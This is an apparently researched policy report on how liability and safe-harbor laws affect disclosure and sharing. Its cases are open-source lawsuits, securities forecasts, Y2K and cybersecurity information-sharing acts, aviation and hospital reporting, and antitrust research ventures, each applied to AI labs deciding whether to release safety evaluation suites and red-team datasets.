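On March 7, 2003, the software company SCO Group sued IBM for $1 billion. SCO said it owned Unix, an older operating system, and that IBM had copied some Unix code into Linux. SCO then wrote to more than 1,500 companies that used Linux, asking for about $700 per server. It also sued two users, DaimlerChrysler and AutoZone. In June 2006, FireStar and DataTern sued the open-source company Red Hat over a patent on a way of connecting programs to databases.

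Wen, Forman and Graham (2013), in *The Impact of Intellectual Property Rights Enforcement on Open Source Software Project Success*, studied how these suits affected related projects on SourceForge, which hosted open-source software. After SCO sued, downloads of projects closely related to the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, fell 15% relative to other projects, and developer activity was 45% lower. Business programs that ran only on Linux did worse, with a 34% relative fall in downloads and 86% less developer activity.

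The 86% figure is much less reliable than it looks. *The Implications of Incumbent Intellectual Property Strategies for Open Source Software Success* (Wen 2012), the dissertation that contains an earlier version of the study, measures developer activity by counting the bug fixes, patches and new features completed each month on 904 projects. Its summary statistics imply that only about two of those projects were business programs for Linux, so a couple of programmers changing jobs could have produced the result. The 45% figure rests on about 21 projects. After the Red Hat suit, activity fell by 84% to 90% in the most exposed groups, but each of these groups had only about four or five projects.

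The download figures are more dependable, because they come from 3,928 projects for the SCO suit and 24,301 for the Red Hat suit. Wen also found no sign that downloads of the exposed projects had already started to fall in the three months before each suit. However, downloads of Linux-only programs as a whole did not fall significantly. The effect appeared only in the business programs, whose users had the most to lose.

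Wen followed the projects for only five months after each suit, so some of the lost users and developers may have come back later. Still, they left quickly, before any court had decided anything. SCO's claim turned out to be weak when a jury decided in 2010 that another company, Novell, owned the Unix copyrights.

The study measured what users and contributors did, not whether owners released less software. But an owner who expects contributors to leave has less reason to release software. In the earlier hypothetical example, outside improvements to an evaluation suite were worth $500,000 to the lab. If a lawsuit reduced them by 45%, the lab's gain from releasing the suite, before legal costs, would fall from $600,000 to $375,000. The lab would then withhold the suite if it saw more than a 1.9% chance of a $20 million claim, down from 3%.

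### IBM's promise not to sue

In January 2005 IBM promised not to enforce 500 of its software patents against anyone working on or using open-source software. IBM sold hardware, software and services that worked with Linux, so it stood to gain if more companies wrote software for Linux.

Wen, Ceccagnoli and Forman (2016), in *Opening Up Intellectual Property Strategy*, examined whether startups responded by releasing more open-source products. They followed 2,054 American software startups from 1999 to 2009 and sorted their products into 33 markets. Using press releases, they counted 242 occasions when a startup offered its first open-source product in a market, and only 85 startups accounted for all of them.

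Startups released more open-source products in markets where IBM had pledged more patent claims, the numbered statements that define what a patent covers. For every 10% increase in pledged claims, the rate of new open-source products rose by 1% to 3%. All 33 markets together averaged 22 new open-source products a year, so a 3% rise would add less than one a year.

The promise had a larger effect in markets where inventions built heavily on earlier ones. The increase was 4.0% to 5.5% in markets near the top of this measure and 0.6% to 1.3% in those near the bottom. AI evaluation tools also build on each other, as Petri does on Inspect, so a legal threat to one widely used tool could discourage work on several others.

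IBM's promise was one of several moves it made to support open-source software. A year earlier it had helped set up a legal defense fund for Linux users, and in August 2004 it had promised not to use its patents against the Linux kernel. Wen and colleagues therefore treat the patent pledge as a proxy for IBM's whole strategy and cannot separate the pledge's effect from that of the other moves. They found that startups did not release more proprietary products in the same markets, which makes it less likely that those markets were simply growing faster.

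This is the best evidence here that lower legal risk leads companies to release more software. But the startups were releasing products to make money, and a lab that gives away an evaluation suite may respond differently because it expects little or no revenue from it. A product also counted as open source if even one of its modules was.

### Lawsuits and company forecasts

Publicly traded companies often forecast their own earnings, although they usually don't have to. Investors may sue a company for misleading them if it predicts a good year and its share price then collapses, or for hiding bad news if it says nothing. An AI lab faces a similar choice when deciding whether to publish its test results.

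In December 1995 Congress created a safe harbor for forecasts that came with "meaningful" warnings about what could go wrong. *The Impact of Securities Litigation Reform on the Disclosure of Forward‐Looking Information* (Johnson, Kasznik and Nelson, 2001) studied 523 computer hardware, software and drug companies. After the law passed, more of them issued forecasts, and the average number of forecasts rose. The increase was larger at companies with a greater risk of being sued, as one would expect if the law caused it. The forecasts did not become significantly less accurate.

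The research compared 1,178 forecasts from 1994 and 1996, according to a press release on Newswise. The additional forecasts were mainly of good news in the distant future and bad news in the near future. The study's main weakness is that the law covered the whole country, which left no unaffected companies for comparison. A strong market for technology companies in 1996 might also have made managers more willing to forecast. The same law made investor lawsuits harder to bring in general, so the safe harbor may not explain the whole increase.

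The U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission's *Report to the President and the Congress on the First Year* (1997) had reached a different conclusion, that companies were still reluctant to reveal much more about their expectations. Companies told the Commission's staff that no judge had yet explained which warnings were good enough, and that they might still be liable under state law. The staff relied on conversations and a review of filings, while Johnson and her coauthors counted forecasts, so their study is better evidence of what high-technology companies did. But the companies' complaints help explain why a safe harbor may have little effect at first.

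Actual lawsuits seem to make companies more guarded. In *Shareholder Litigation and Changes in Disclosure Behavior*, Rogers and Van Buskirk (2008) studied companies sued in 827 investor lawsuits over disclosure, filed between 1996 and 2005. After being sued, the companies were less likely to issue earnings forecasts or hold earnings calls. The forecasts they did issue covered less distant periods, contained fewer numbers and gave wider ranges. The forecasts' accuracy had not changed, so the companies did not seem to have lost the ability to forecast.

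But sued companies differ from others in many ways. Companies are often sued because something has gone badly wrong, and their managers might have become more cautious even without a lawsuit. Rogers and Van Buskirk allowed for some of these differences, such as a change of chief executive. Lowry (2009), in *Discussion of 'shareholder litigation and changes in disclosure behavior'*, accepted that the decline appeared robust but questioned how much we can learn from it.

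Two later studies tried to avoid this problem by looking at legal changes that companies did not choose, and they reached opposite conclusions. Bourveau, Lou and Wang (2018), in *Shareholder litigation and corporate disclosure*, studied laws that 23 states adopted between 1989 and 2005 on derivative lawsuits, in which shareholders sue managers on the company's behalf. The laws required shareholders always to ask the company's board to sue first, and boards usually refuse.

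In 30,873 annual observations of companies from 1998 to 2007, Bourveau and his coauthors found that companies issued more forecasts after their state adopted such a law. The reported increase of 12% is on a logarithmic scale and corresponds to about 29% more forecasts for an average company. Forecasts of good news and of bad news both increased. Only five states adopted the laws during the years covered by the forecast data, so the estimate depends heavily on what happened in those states.

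The other study, by Joel Houston and three coauthors, found that companies said less when lawsuits became harder to win. The American Accounting Association reported the results in *Company lawsuit risk may be disagreeable to its execs but benefits investors* (2019). In 1999 a federal appeals court made it harder for investors to sue companies in California and eight other western states. Houston's team matched 467 companies in those states with an equal number elsewhere and compared the four years before the ruling with the four years after.

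Before the ruling, the two groups issued about the same number of forecasts. Three years after it, the western companies averaged 2.5 a year and the others 3.5. Western companies were also about 6% less likely to issue any forecast in a given year. After a 2007 Supreme Court decision made the rules more uniform across the country, the western companies became more likely to issue forecasts.

Houston's study is more convincing because investor class actions fell by 50% more in the western states than elsewhere after the 1999 ruling. By contrast, *The need to validate exogenous shocks* (Donelson, Kettell and colleagues, 2022) found that the state laws in Bourveau's study had no meaningful effect on the number of derivative lawsuits from 1996 to 2015. If those laws did not reduce legal risk, we can't use them to learn how companies respond when it falls.

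Toynbee (2021) summarizes the same research in *The Need to Validate Exogenous Shocks* and adds that small changes in the statistical model altered the results for disclosure and other company behavior. Some of these outcomes had also started to change before the states passed the laws. Bourveau and his coauthors had checked their own data for such early changes and found none, so the dispute is partly about which model to trust.

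Houston's result is also uncertain because the technology crash of 2000 began within a year of the ruling, and many technology companies were in California. Matching each company with a similar one elsewhere reduces this problem but may not remove it. However, the team found a similar decline in forecasts after Nevada weakened its liability rules in 2001.

Houston's result can be consistent with the study of the 1995 safe harbor because the two legal changes differed. The safe harbor specifically protected companies that made forecasts, while the 1999 ruling also made it harder to sue companies for leaving out important information, so silence became safer too. A company's response may therefore depend on whether the law mainly punishes it for what it says or for what it leaves out.

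AI labs can face claims for publishing test results or for hiding them. A plaintiff can use a published result as evidence, and a jury can be angered to learn that a lab hid one, as the New Mexico case against Meta suggests. But a lab has no general duty to give away its evaluation suite, so keeping the suite private rarely gives anyone a reason to sue. Houston's finding therefore suggests that liability could encourage labs to publish results, but it is little evidence of whether liability would encourage them to release tools.

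### Reporting one's own mistakes

Since the mid-1990s, the US Environmental Protection Agency's Audit Policy has reduced or waived the punitive part of fines for companies that find their own violations, report them promptly and fix them. It is meant to reassure companies that might otherwise avoid looking for violations because the agency could use the findings against them. An AI lab might avoid running safety tests for much the same reason.

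Short and Toffel (2008), in *Coerced Confessions*, used data on individual facilities to study what led companies to report their own violations under this policy. Facilities were more likely to do so if regulators had recently taken enforcement measures against them or if they had immunity from prosecution for the violations they reported. Leniency therefore seems to have worked best when combined with a real threat of getting caught.

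The study's main weakness is that regulators tend to inspect facilities they suspect of breaking the rules, and those facilities have more to report. The study also could not count violations that companies found but never reported.

The number of reports may also give too favorable a picture. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) compared the violations that companies reported under the Audit Policy with those that the agency found through its usual enforcement. The self-reported violations were typically minor and more likely to involve paperwork than pollution. The study didn't compare companies' behavior before and after the policy, so it doesn't show how they would have behaved without it. Companies might have reported minor violations because they had few serious ones, or because they chose not to report the serious ones.

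A safe harbor for AI testing could have the same problem. Labs might release many harmless tests under it and withhold those that reveal serious dangers. The policy would then look successful if judged by the number of releases, just as the Environmental Protection Agency could point to a large number of reports.

Research on doctors' apologies raises a different doubt. Most American states have laws that stop patients from using a doctor's apology as evidence in a malpractice trial. Lawmakers hoped doctors would apologize more and patients would sue less. In *"Sorry" Is Never Enough*, McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi (2019) tested whether patients did sue less, using eight years of claims data from a large malpractice insurer, which covered 90% of the country's doctors in one specialty.

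Among doctors who did not regularly perform surgery, the laws increased both the chance of a lawsuit and the average payment. The laws had no substantial effect on surgeons. One explanation is that an apology can tell a patient that the doctor made a mistake. The patient can't use the apology in court, but can hire a lawyer and look for other evidence. Surgical patients are more likely to know already that something went wrong.

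The study covers only one specialty, and it measured lawsuits rather than apologies, so it does not show whether doctors became more open. But it shows why a rule that keeps shared safety information out of court might not make sharing legally safe. In the earlier calculation for test results, publication raised the chance of a lawsuit from *s* to *t*. A ban on using the published results as evidence would reduce the cost of some suits, but an injured customer could still learn from the results that the lab's model was to blame.

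### Avandia

GlaxoSmithKline's experience with the diabetes drug Avandia is the clearest example of a company sharing data that outsiders then used against it. In 2004 New York's attorney general sued the company for hiding unfavorable trials of a different drug, the antidepressant Paxil. To settle the case, GlaxoSmithKline agreed to post summaries of its clinical trials on a public website.

Steven Nissen, a cardiologist, and Kathy Wolski, a statistician, used the website to study Avandia. They combined the results of 42 trials, many of which had never appeared in a journal. Their article in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in May 2007 reported that the odds of a heart attack were 43% higher for patients taking Avandia, though the data were compatible with any increase from 3% to 98%. Sales fell sharply, and thousands of patients sued.

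GlaxoSmithKline had little choice but to post the data, because it had been accused of hiding other results. It had also combined the Avandia trials itself and given regulators an analysis that pointed to a higher risk of heart problems. Patients' lawyers could have demanded that analysis in discovery if they had known enough to sue. Posting the data mainly let outsiders find the problem sooner.

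GlaxoSmithKline was also penalized for not sharing information. In 2012 it pleaded guilty to several federal charges, including failing to give regulators certain safety data on Avandia, as part of a $3 billion settlement that also covered other drugs.

Outsiders may also draw wrong conclusions from shared data. In 2013 American regulators lifted most of their restrictions on Avandia after a new review of a large trial found no increase in heart attacks compared with standard diabetes drugs. This did little for the company, which had already lost most of the drug's sales and settled many of the lawsuits. A lab that releases a test faces a similar risk, because someone may run it badly and publish an alarming result before the lab can respond.

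GlaxoSmithKline kept sharing data after the lawsuits, and in 2013 it started giving outside researchers access to detailed data on individual trial participants, with names and other identifying details removed. Public pressure and a damaged reputation may explain this better than the lawsuits do, but one company's history is not enough to separate these causes.

### Which cases resemble a free evaluation suite

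The studies correspond to different things an AI lab or its users might do.

| Study | Change in legal risk | What happened | Closest equivalent in AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen, Forman and Graham | Rose | Fewer downloads and contributions | Using or improving a free test |
| Wen and colleagues | Fell | Slightly more open-source products | Releasing a test |
| Johnson and colleagues | Fell for forecasts | More forecasts | Publishing results |
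| Rogers and Van Buskirk | Companies had been sued | Fewer and vaguer forecasts | Publishing results |
| Bourveau and colleagues | May not have changed | More forecasts | Publishing results |
| Houston and coauthors | Fell, including for silence | Fewer forecasts | Publishing results |
| Short and Toffel | Enforcement, or immunity for those who reported | More self-reporting | Running a test and reporting problems |
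| Pfaff and Sanchirico | Fell for those who reported | Mostly minor violations reported | Running a test and reporting problems |
| McMichael and coauthors | Fell for apologies as evidence | More lawsuits against some doctors | Telling people about a failure |

The two open-source studies are the closest match for a free evaluation suite. They involve software that strangers can download, change and build on, and the people deciding whether to use or contribute to it are often engineers at other companies. Both suggest that legal risk matters. The Avandia case is the closest match for releasing a red-team dataset with the model's replies, because outsiders analyzed data the company had made public and reached their own conclusions.

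However, the open-source studies are about copyright and patents, while the main danger for an evaluation suite is that somebody gets hurt. A patent owner can promise not to enforce its patents, as IBM did, but nobody can promise on behalf of future accident victims that they won't sue, because nobody knows who they will be. A lab can reduce this risk through insurance or careful design, but only lawmakers or courts can limit what a stranger may claim.

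Patent law can also make careful people liable, because a programmer can infringe a patent without having heard of it, and anyone who uses the program may infringe it too. That helps explain why businesses might avoid a Linux program as soon as somebody sues. Under negligence law, by contrast, a lab can protect itself by testing its scoring code and warning hospitals not to rely on it. A company that only runs the suite on its own computers has little reason to fear an injury claim. Users would therefore probably react less to an injury lawsuit over Petri than they did to SCO's claims over Linux.

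The lab itself might react more strongly to the risk of an injury lawsuit than to a patent dispute. Patent disputes are usually about money, and programmers can sometimes rewrite the disputed code. A lab cannot undo a death, and the publicity from one could damage its whole business. Releasing a dataset with illegal content could also lead to criminal charges, which none of these studies covers. So the 15% fall in downloads and the 1% to 3% rise in new products are poor estimates of how much a new injury law would change what labs release.

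### The lack of evidence from AI labs

None of these studies covers AI labs, and there seems to be no comparable before-and-after study of how labs' sharing responds to legal risk. The Foundation Model Transparency Index fell between 2024 and 2025, but nobody has linked the fall to a particular law or lawsuit.

Such a study would be hard to do because only a few companies build the most advanced models, and each may release just a few important safety tools in a year. If two labs each delayed one release for reasons unrelated to the law, the total could fall sharply. Wen had the same problem with the two business programs for Linux.

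Researchers would also struggle to find a comparison group. The EU's new product liability rules will apply in some countries later than in others, which would normally help isolate their effect. But a lab that posts a test online usually makes it available everywhere at once, so comparing Austria with Germany, for example, would reveal little about the lab's decision to share it.

A better approach might be to compare different resources from the same labs. If a new law increased legal risk for owners of red-team datasets but not for owners of interpretability libraries, researchers could see whether labs released fewer datasets but kept releasing libraries. They would also need the labs' help to account for partial releases and private sharing, and a lab worried about lawsuits might not want to describe these in writing.

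## How safe harbors in other fields are built

When Congress protected company forecasts in 1995, companies seem to have issued more of them. When states kept doctors' apologies out of court, patients sued some doctors more often. Both kinds of law promised people that speaking openly wouldn't hurt them, but the forecast law blocked certain claims altogether, while the apology laws removed only one piece of evidence. Lawmakers who write a safe harbor have to settle five things:

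- who qualifies
- what material the law covers
- what protection it gives
- what conditions people must meet
- what it excludes

The forecast law covers "forward-looking" statements by public companies. Investors cannot win damages over a forecast if the company labeled it as one and added meaningful warnings. The law excludes financial statements, suits by the Securities and Exchange Commission and a company's first sale of shares to the public, so it wouldn't cover a forecast in Anthropic's recent filing.

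Safe harbors differ most in the protection they give. Immunity ends a lawsuit at the start, while a higher standard of proof only makes the suit harder to win. If a law makes a document inadmissible, the jury never sees it, but the other side's lawyers may still read it in discovery and use it to look for evidence they can present. An evidentiary privilege can stop them from reading it. Some laws only reduce a penalty or exempt documents from public records requests.

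### Company statements about the year 2000

Many older computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year and would have read 2000 as 1900. Banks and hospitals needed to know whether their suppliers' systems would keep working, but suppliers feared being sued if their answers proved wrong. In the *Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act* (1998), the U.S. Congress found that fear of liability was "impeding the disclosure and exchange" of this information. Burton's *Year 2000 Readiness Disclosure Act* quotes the White House's aim of protecting people who shared such information "in good faith".

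This is the closest precedent for AI safety results, because it covered "test plans, test dates, test results" and known problems. Anyone who made such a statement qualified, including government bodies and people who had only reviewed it. The act gave several kinds of protection:

- A court could not admit a "readiness disclosure" against its maker "to prove the accuracy or truth" of what it said. To qualify, the disclosure had to be in writing, carry that label and concern the maker's own systems, products or services.
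- Someone who sued over a false statement needed "clear and convincing evidence" that it mattered and that its maker had lied, meant to mislead or been reckless. People who repeated someone else's statement could protect themselves by saying that they had not checked it.
- Federal agencies could collect information through special requests. Nobody could use the answers in a civil suit, but anyone could use the same information if they obtained it separately.
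- Antitrust law did not apply to cooperation that was solely for fixing or avoiding these failures, unless it led to a boycott, a division of the market or an agreement on prices or output.

The act also had extensive exclusions. Regulators could still use the statements in enforcement cases, and investors could still sue over statements in securities filings. Sales pitches to consumers got no protection, and a judge could lift the evidence rule in cases of bad faith or fraud. The act preserved every claim "not based exclusively on year 2000 statements".

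Suppose a company announced that its heart monitor had passed its tests, and the monitor failed on January 1, 2000. An injured patient could still sue over the faulty monitor and demand the company's test records. But a hospital that bought the monitor because of the announcement could no longer win by showing only that the company had been careless. It would need strong proof that the company had been reckless or worse.

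The 1998 act's evidence rule was also narrow. Read literally, it blocked only the use of a disclosure to prove that its contents were true. A lawyer might still have offered the disclosure to show that the company knew of a problem by a certain date, which is how plaintiffs often use an AI lab's safety reports.

The act also did little for companies that released testing tools, although it protected those that published test results. Many firms sold software that searched for date errors. The act covered statements made in selling this software only if the seller warned buyers that their legal rights might be reduced. If the software missed an error, ordinary law still applied to its maker.

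There seems to be no study comparing disclosures before and after the act. Such a study would have trouble isolating the act's effect, because the Securities and Exchange Commission told public companies to disclose more about their readiness that same summer, and the deadline was getting closer. The protection applied only to statements made by July 14, 2001. The danger had a known date, unlike the dangers of AI, so Congress could let the law expire without much argument.

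### Sharing warnings about cyberattacks

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives broader immunity but covers less material. It protects companies that share a "cyber threat indicator", such as the address of a malicious website or a description of a software flaw, or a "defensive measure" against an attack. They can share these with each other or the government. According to the U.S. Code's *Protection from liability* (2024), "No cause of action shall lie or be maintained in any court" over sharing that follows the act's rules, and courts must dismiss such suits promptly.

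The main rules are in the U.S. Code's *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats*. A company may share only for a cybersecurity purpose, and it must protect the material from unauthorized access and remove personal information it knows is unrelated to the threat. To be immune when it shares with the federal government, it must also use an approved channel.

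The act exempts these exchanges from antitrust law and from state and federal public records laws. States cannot use the shared material to punish a company for lawful activity, though they can use it to write better cybersecurity rules. The U.S. Code's *Construction and preemption* leaves contracts and whistleblower protections in place and does not protect price fixing or the exchange of business plans.

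The immunity covers only the sharing of information. If hackers steal a bank's customer records and the bank warns its competitors, nobody can sue it over the warning, but customers can still sue over the theft and demand the bank's internal logs. People harmed by the warning itself lose their claims. If the bank mistakenly lists a small retailer's website as malicious and other companies block it, the retailer cannot sue the bank as long as the bank followed the rules, even if the bank was careless. A version of the bill in the Cyber Policy Portal, an online database, would not have required courts to dismiss suits over gross negligence or willful misconduct, but the enacted section has no such exception.

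The act also creates no duty to share, and no duty "to warn or act" on what a company receives. Without that second clause, a company might have refused to receive warnings for fear of being blamed later for ignoring one. The clause doesn't cancel duties under other laws, so a court could still find a company negligent for not fixing a known flaw.

### A law that keeps expiring

Congress set the act to expire after ten years, on September 30, 2025. Its protections lapsed from October 1 to November 12, 2025, and again from January 31 to February 3, 2026 (Bureaucracy Times, *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice*, 2026). The latest extension, which became law on September 2, moved the expiry date to December 11, 2026 (EconoTimes, *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting*, 2026).

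Material that companies shared before a lapse stays protected, but lawyers are less sure about material shared during one. Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026* explains that Congress simply replaced the old end date with a new one. The act now reads as though it had been in force continuously since 2015, and Wiley Connect's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) describes the renewal as retroactive. But a company deciding in October 2025 whether to share something could not have known that Congress would renew the act this way.

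Almost nobody in the dispute over renewing the information sharing law objects to its protections. Starks (2026) reports in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* that 35 business groups want a ten-year renewal in the annual defense bill. The renewal is in the House version of the bill but not the Senate version. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, refuses to support a long renewal without new limits on how officials deal with social media companies.

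The lapses were a rough test of whether companies need the protection. Michael Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange this kind of information. He said he had not seen "too much change" in sharing, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), but he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organizations from starting to share. His members already had sharing agreements and habits, and many companies probably expected Congress to renew the law. A lab that has never released a safety tool is more like the new organizations than like his members.

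### Who used the government's system

Under the 2015 act, the Department of Homeland Security runs Automated Indicator Sharing, a free service that passes warnings between computers. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025) found that the service went from 304 participants in 2020 to 105 in 2024, and from 252 to 87 outside the federal government.

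The number of warnings depended on a few large contributors. It fell from almost 10 million in 2021 to about 810,000 in 2022, after a federal agency that had supplied about 9 million stopped taking part. It rose to more than 10 million in 2024, mainly because of one cybersecurity company, which supplied 89% of the warnings in the collection open to all participants.

The act was fully in force throughout, so immunity was not enough to keep companies in the service. The inspector general blamed inadequate recruitment. Companies may also have moved to private groups or commercial services, which the figures don't cover, so total sharing may not have fallen. Another review, the Intelligence Community Office of the Inspector General's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025), lists complaints that many warnings lacked context and that companies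 were tired of receiving so many.

Legal fears also remained after ten years, so the safe harbor apparently had not reassured every company it protects. The same review found that some companies still believed sharing could cause antitrust trouble, even though the act explicitly exempts it. Some also expected regulators to treat them worse if they cooperated with law enforcement. Yet senior prosecutors could not recall a single criminal case that had used the shared information as evidence.

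Definitions can also go out of date. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) notes that the act does not specifically address AI. A prompt that gets a chatbot to write malicious software might count as a threat indicator, but a test showing that the chatbot encourages self-harm would not.

### Pilots and air crashes

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, D.C., killing all 92 people aboard, after its crew misunderstood how low they could safely fly. A United crew had nearly made the same mistake six weeks earlier. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA.

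The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a reporting program the following year. Pilots were wary of admitting mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses, so NASA has collected the reports since 1976. NASA removes names and other identifying details before adding a report to its public database.

A pilot who breaks a rule can avoid a fine or suspension by reporting the incident to NASA within ten days. The violation must be inadvertent and must not involve an accident or a crime, and the FAA must not have found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years. The FAA cannot use the report against the pilot, but it can still investigate using other evidence and put the violation on the pilot's record. The program protects pilots from a regulator, but it does not protect an airline from lawsuits by passengers injured in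 an accident.

Under a separate law on crashes, no part of a National Transportation Safety Board accident report "may be admitted into evidence or used in a civil action for damages". The Board's regulations apply this ban only to the Board's conclusions about causes. Passengers who sue can therefore use the investigators' factual reports, but their lawyers must prove the cause with their own experts.

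Airlines also run programs in which employees report safety problems internally. Federal law keeps the FAA from releasing these reports to the public, but judges have disagreed about whether crash victims can demand them from the airline. A federal judge in Florida recognized a limited privilege in 1997, in a case about an American Airlines crash in Colombia. A federal judge in Kentucky refused to recognize one in 2008, in a case about a Comair crash in Lexington. Employees therefore cannot be certain that their reports will stay private.

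### Dangerous roads

The federal government pays states to find and repair dangerous roads, but a state's list of those roads can show that it knew someone might get hurt there. States complained that the program was creating evidence for people suing them. Congress responded in 1987 with a law, 23 U.S.C. 409, which it later strengthened. Under the law, data that agencies compile or collect for these programs "shall not be subject to discovery or admitted into evidence" in a suit over an accident at a listed location.

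The Supreme Court upheld the law in *Pierce County v. Guillen* (2003). Ignacio Guillen's wife died in a crash at an intersection in Washington State in July 1996. The county had already asked for federal money to improve the intersection and got it three weeks after her death. Guillen wanted the county's records of earlier accidents there, but the county said the law protected them.

The Court decided that protection depends on why an agency has the information. If the sheriff wrote accident reports for ordinary police work, Guillen could get them from the sheriff. He could not get copies the public works department had collected for its funding application, or material the department had created for that purpose. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that Congress did not want the program to become "an effort-free tool in litigation", but had not meant to leave victims worse off than they would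 have been without it.

Guillen could therefore prove how often cars had crashed at the intersection, but he could not use the county's analysis of the danger. That analysis might have been the best evidence that officials knew the intersection was dangerous.

### Hospital mistakes

The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 gives one of the strongest protections. It lets hospitals and other healthcare providers send reports of mistakes to approved patient safety organizations, which look for patterns across many providers. The law classifies the reports and analyses as "patient safety work product", which opposing parties generally cannot demand in discovery or use in court. Anyone who leaks them can be fined.

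A hospital must prepare the material for reporting to such an organization and keep it in a system set up for that purpose. The act does not protect medical records, bills, any other "original patient or provider record", or information that exists separately from the reporting system. The protection also has a narrow exception for criminal cases. A patient who received the wrong drug can therefore obtain the chart and question the nurse, but usually cannot read the hospital's study of how the mistake happened.

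Hospitals have an obvious reason to put as much as possible into the protected system. In *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida* (2017), the family of a woman with a severe neurological injury asked for the hospital's reports on harmful incidents, which patients in Florida have a constitutional right to see. The hospital said some of them were patient safety work product. Florida's Supreme Court ordered it to hand them over, because state law required hospitals to keep such records whether or not they joined the federal system. In *Daley v. Teruel* (2018), where the facts were different, an Illinois appeals court let a hospital withhold incident reports from a dead patient's estate.

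The disputes have not stopped hospitals from taking part. In 2019 the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services reported that 59% of general acute-care hospitals in Medicare worked with a patient safety organization, and that nearly all of those hospitals found it valuable. But these organizations offer advice and comparisons with peers as well as legal protection, so the figure doesn't measure the effect of the privilege.

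| Safe harbor | Protected material | Protection | Main condition | What injured people can still use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 year 2000 act | Statements about readiness | Limits on evidence, higher standard of proof | Written label for the evidence rule | Test records and the faulty product |
| 2015 cybersecurity act | Threat warnings and defenses | Immunity for sharing | Remove unrelated personal data | Evidence about the attack |
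| NASA pilot reports | Reports of inadvertent violations | No fine or suspension | Report within ten days | Evidence about any accident |
| 23 U.S.C. 409 | Data gathered for federal road programs | Barred from discovery and evidence | Gathered for that purpose | Police reports, from the police |
| Patient Safety Act | Reports and analyses of mistakes | Privilege and confidentiality | Prepared within a reporting system | Medical records and witnesses |

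### Why the facts usually stay open

A safe harbor for sharing only needs to remove the legal risk that sharing adds. A hospital that gives a patient the wrong drug owes compensation whether or not it reports the mistake. If the law protects the report but leaves the patient's chart available as evidence, the hospital loses a reason to stay silent but still owes compensation. Justice Thomas's reading of the road law follows the same logic.

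Safe harbors don't always work this well. In the earlier invented example, a lawsuit cost a lab $20 million if the plaintiff's lawyers didn't have its bad test results and $70 million if they did. The lawyers found private results 90% of the time, and publishing them raised the chance of a suit from 10% to 12%. The table compares two possible safe harbors for that lab.

| Rule | Legal cost added by running the test | Legal cost added by publishing the results |
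|---|---|---|
| No safe harbor | $4.5 million | $1.9 million |
| Published report inadmissible, lab's records open | $4.5 million | $1.3 million to $1.9 million |
| Report and records both privileged | $0 | $0.4 million |

Making only the published report inadmissible saves the lab at most $600,000. It may save nothing, because the plaintiff's lawyers can use the report to work out exactly which records to request, and the saving would disappear if they always got them. The apology laws may have had disappointing results for the same reason.

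A full privilege would remove nearly all the legal cost of publishing results, as well as the legal cost of running the test. But the lab would pay $50 million less in a suit where the results would otherwise have come out, and most of that would probably come from what victims recover. Some victims would lose their cases because they could no longer prove that the lab knew of the danger. Others would have to pay experts to reconstruct what the lab had already measured, which many families cannot afford. The lab would also have less reason to fix the problems it found.

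AI tests make it harder to separate the report from the facts. A medical chart exists before anyone analyzes the mistake, and crashes happen whether or not an engineer counts them. But a model's failure rate on 1,000 conversations about self-harm may exist only because the lab ran the test. If a statute protected "safety test results", the victim might have no original record to demand. The nearest equivalent is the model itself. An expert could test it again, but only if the lab had kept the version that caused the harm and a court ordered the lab to provide access.

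### When rivals build a test together

Protections for reports do little to help against an antitrust suit. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the largest American carmakers of using a joint research program on pollution controls to delay the introduction of those controls. The companies had promised to share their results, and the government said they had also agreed not to compete in developing and installing the devices. They settled without admitting wrongdoing. Labs that build safety tests together could face a similar accusation, for example from a small competitor that says the test was designed to make its models fail.

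Someone who wins an American antitrust case normally collects three times their losses. Congress worried that this was discouraging useful research, so it passed a law in 1984 that is now called the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. The act has the same five parts as the other safe harbors:

- Companies and other organizations in a joint research or production venture qualify.
- The material includes experiments, the testing of engineering techniques, and "the collection, exchange, and analysis of research or production information".
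- A court cannot treat the venture as automatically illegal and must weigh its benefits against the harm to competition. A registered venture that loses pays actual damages instead of triple damages, plus interest and legal costs.
- To register, the members must tell the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission who they are and what the venture is for, within 90 days of signing their agreement. The government then publishes a notice.
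- The act excludes exchanges about prices, costs or sales that the research doesn't reasonably require, and most agreements that restrict what the members can sell.

If a shared test wrongly cost a competitor $10 million in sales, a registered venture would owe $10 million instead of $30 million. The venture could also recover its legal fees if the suit was frivolous. Registration doesn't stop the government from suing to end an arrangement, and it doesn't affect injury claims by hospital patients or anyone else. It gives much weaker protection than the exemptions for cybersecurity warnings and year 2000 problems, but it covers far more kinds of work and has no expiry date.

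AI organizations have already registered under the act. One is MLCommons, a consortium of companies and academics that publishes AI benchmarks, including a safety test called AILuminate. Its registration notice discloses its members and general purpose but no test questions, so a group could register a shared red-team dataset and keep the prompts private.

Standard-setting is harder to protect. In 2004 Congress extended the limit on damages to organizations that develop standards, but generally not to participating companies that stand to benefit from the result. The Standards Authority that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are reportedly planning might therefore be protected when the three labs are not. The labs' joint work on a test could still qualify as research, but registration probably wouldn't cover an agreement not to sell models that failed it, because that would restrict what each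 lab could sell.

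## Safe-harbor designs for shared AI safety work

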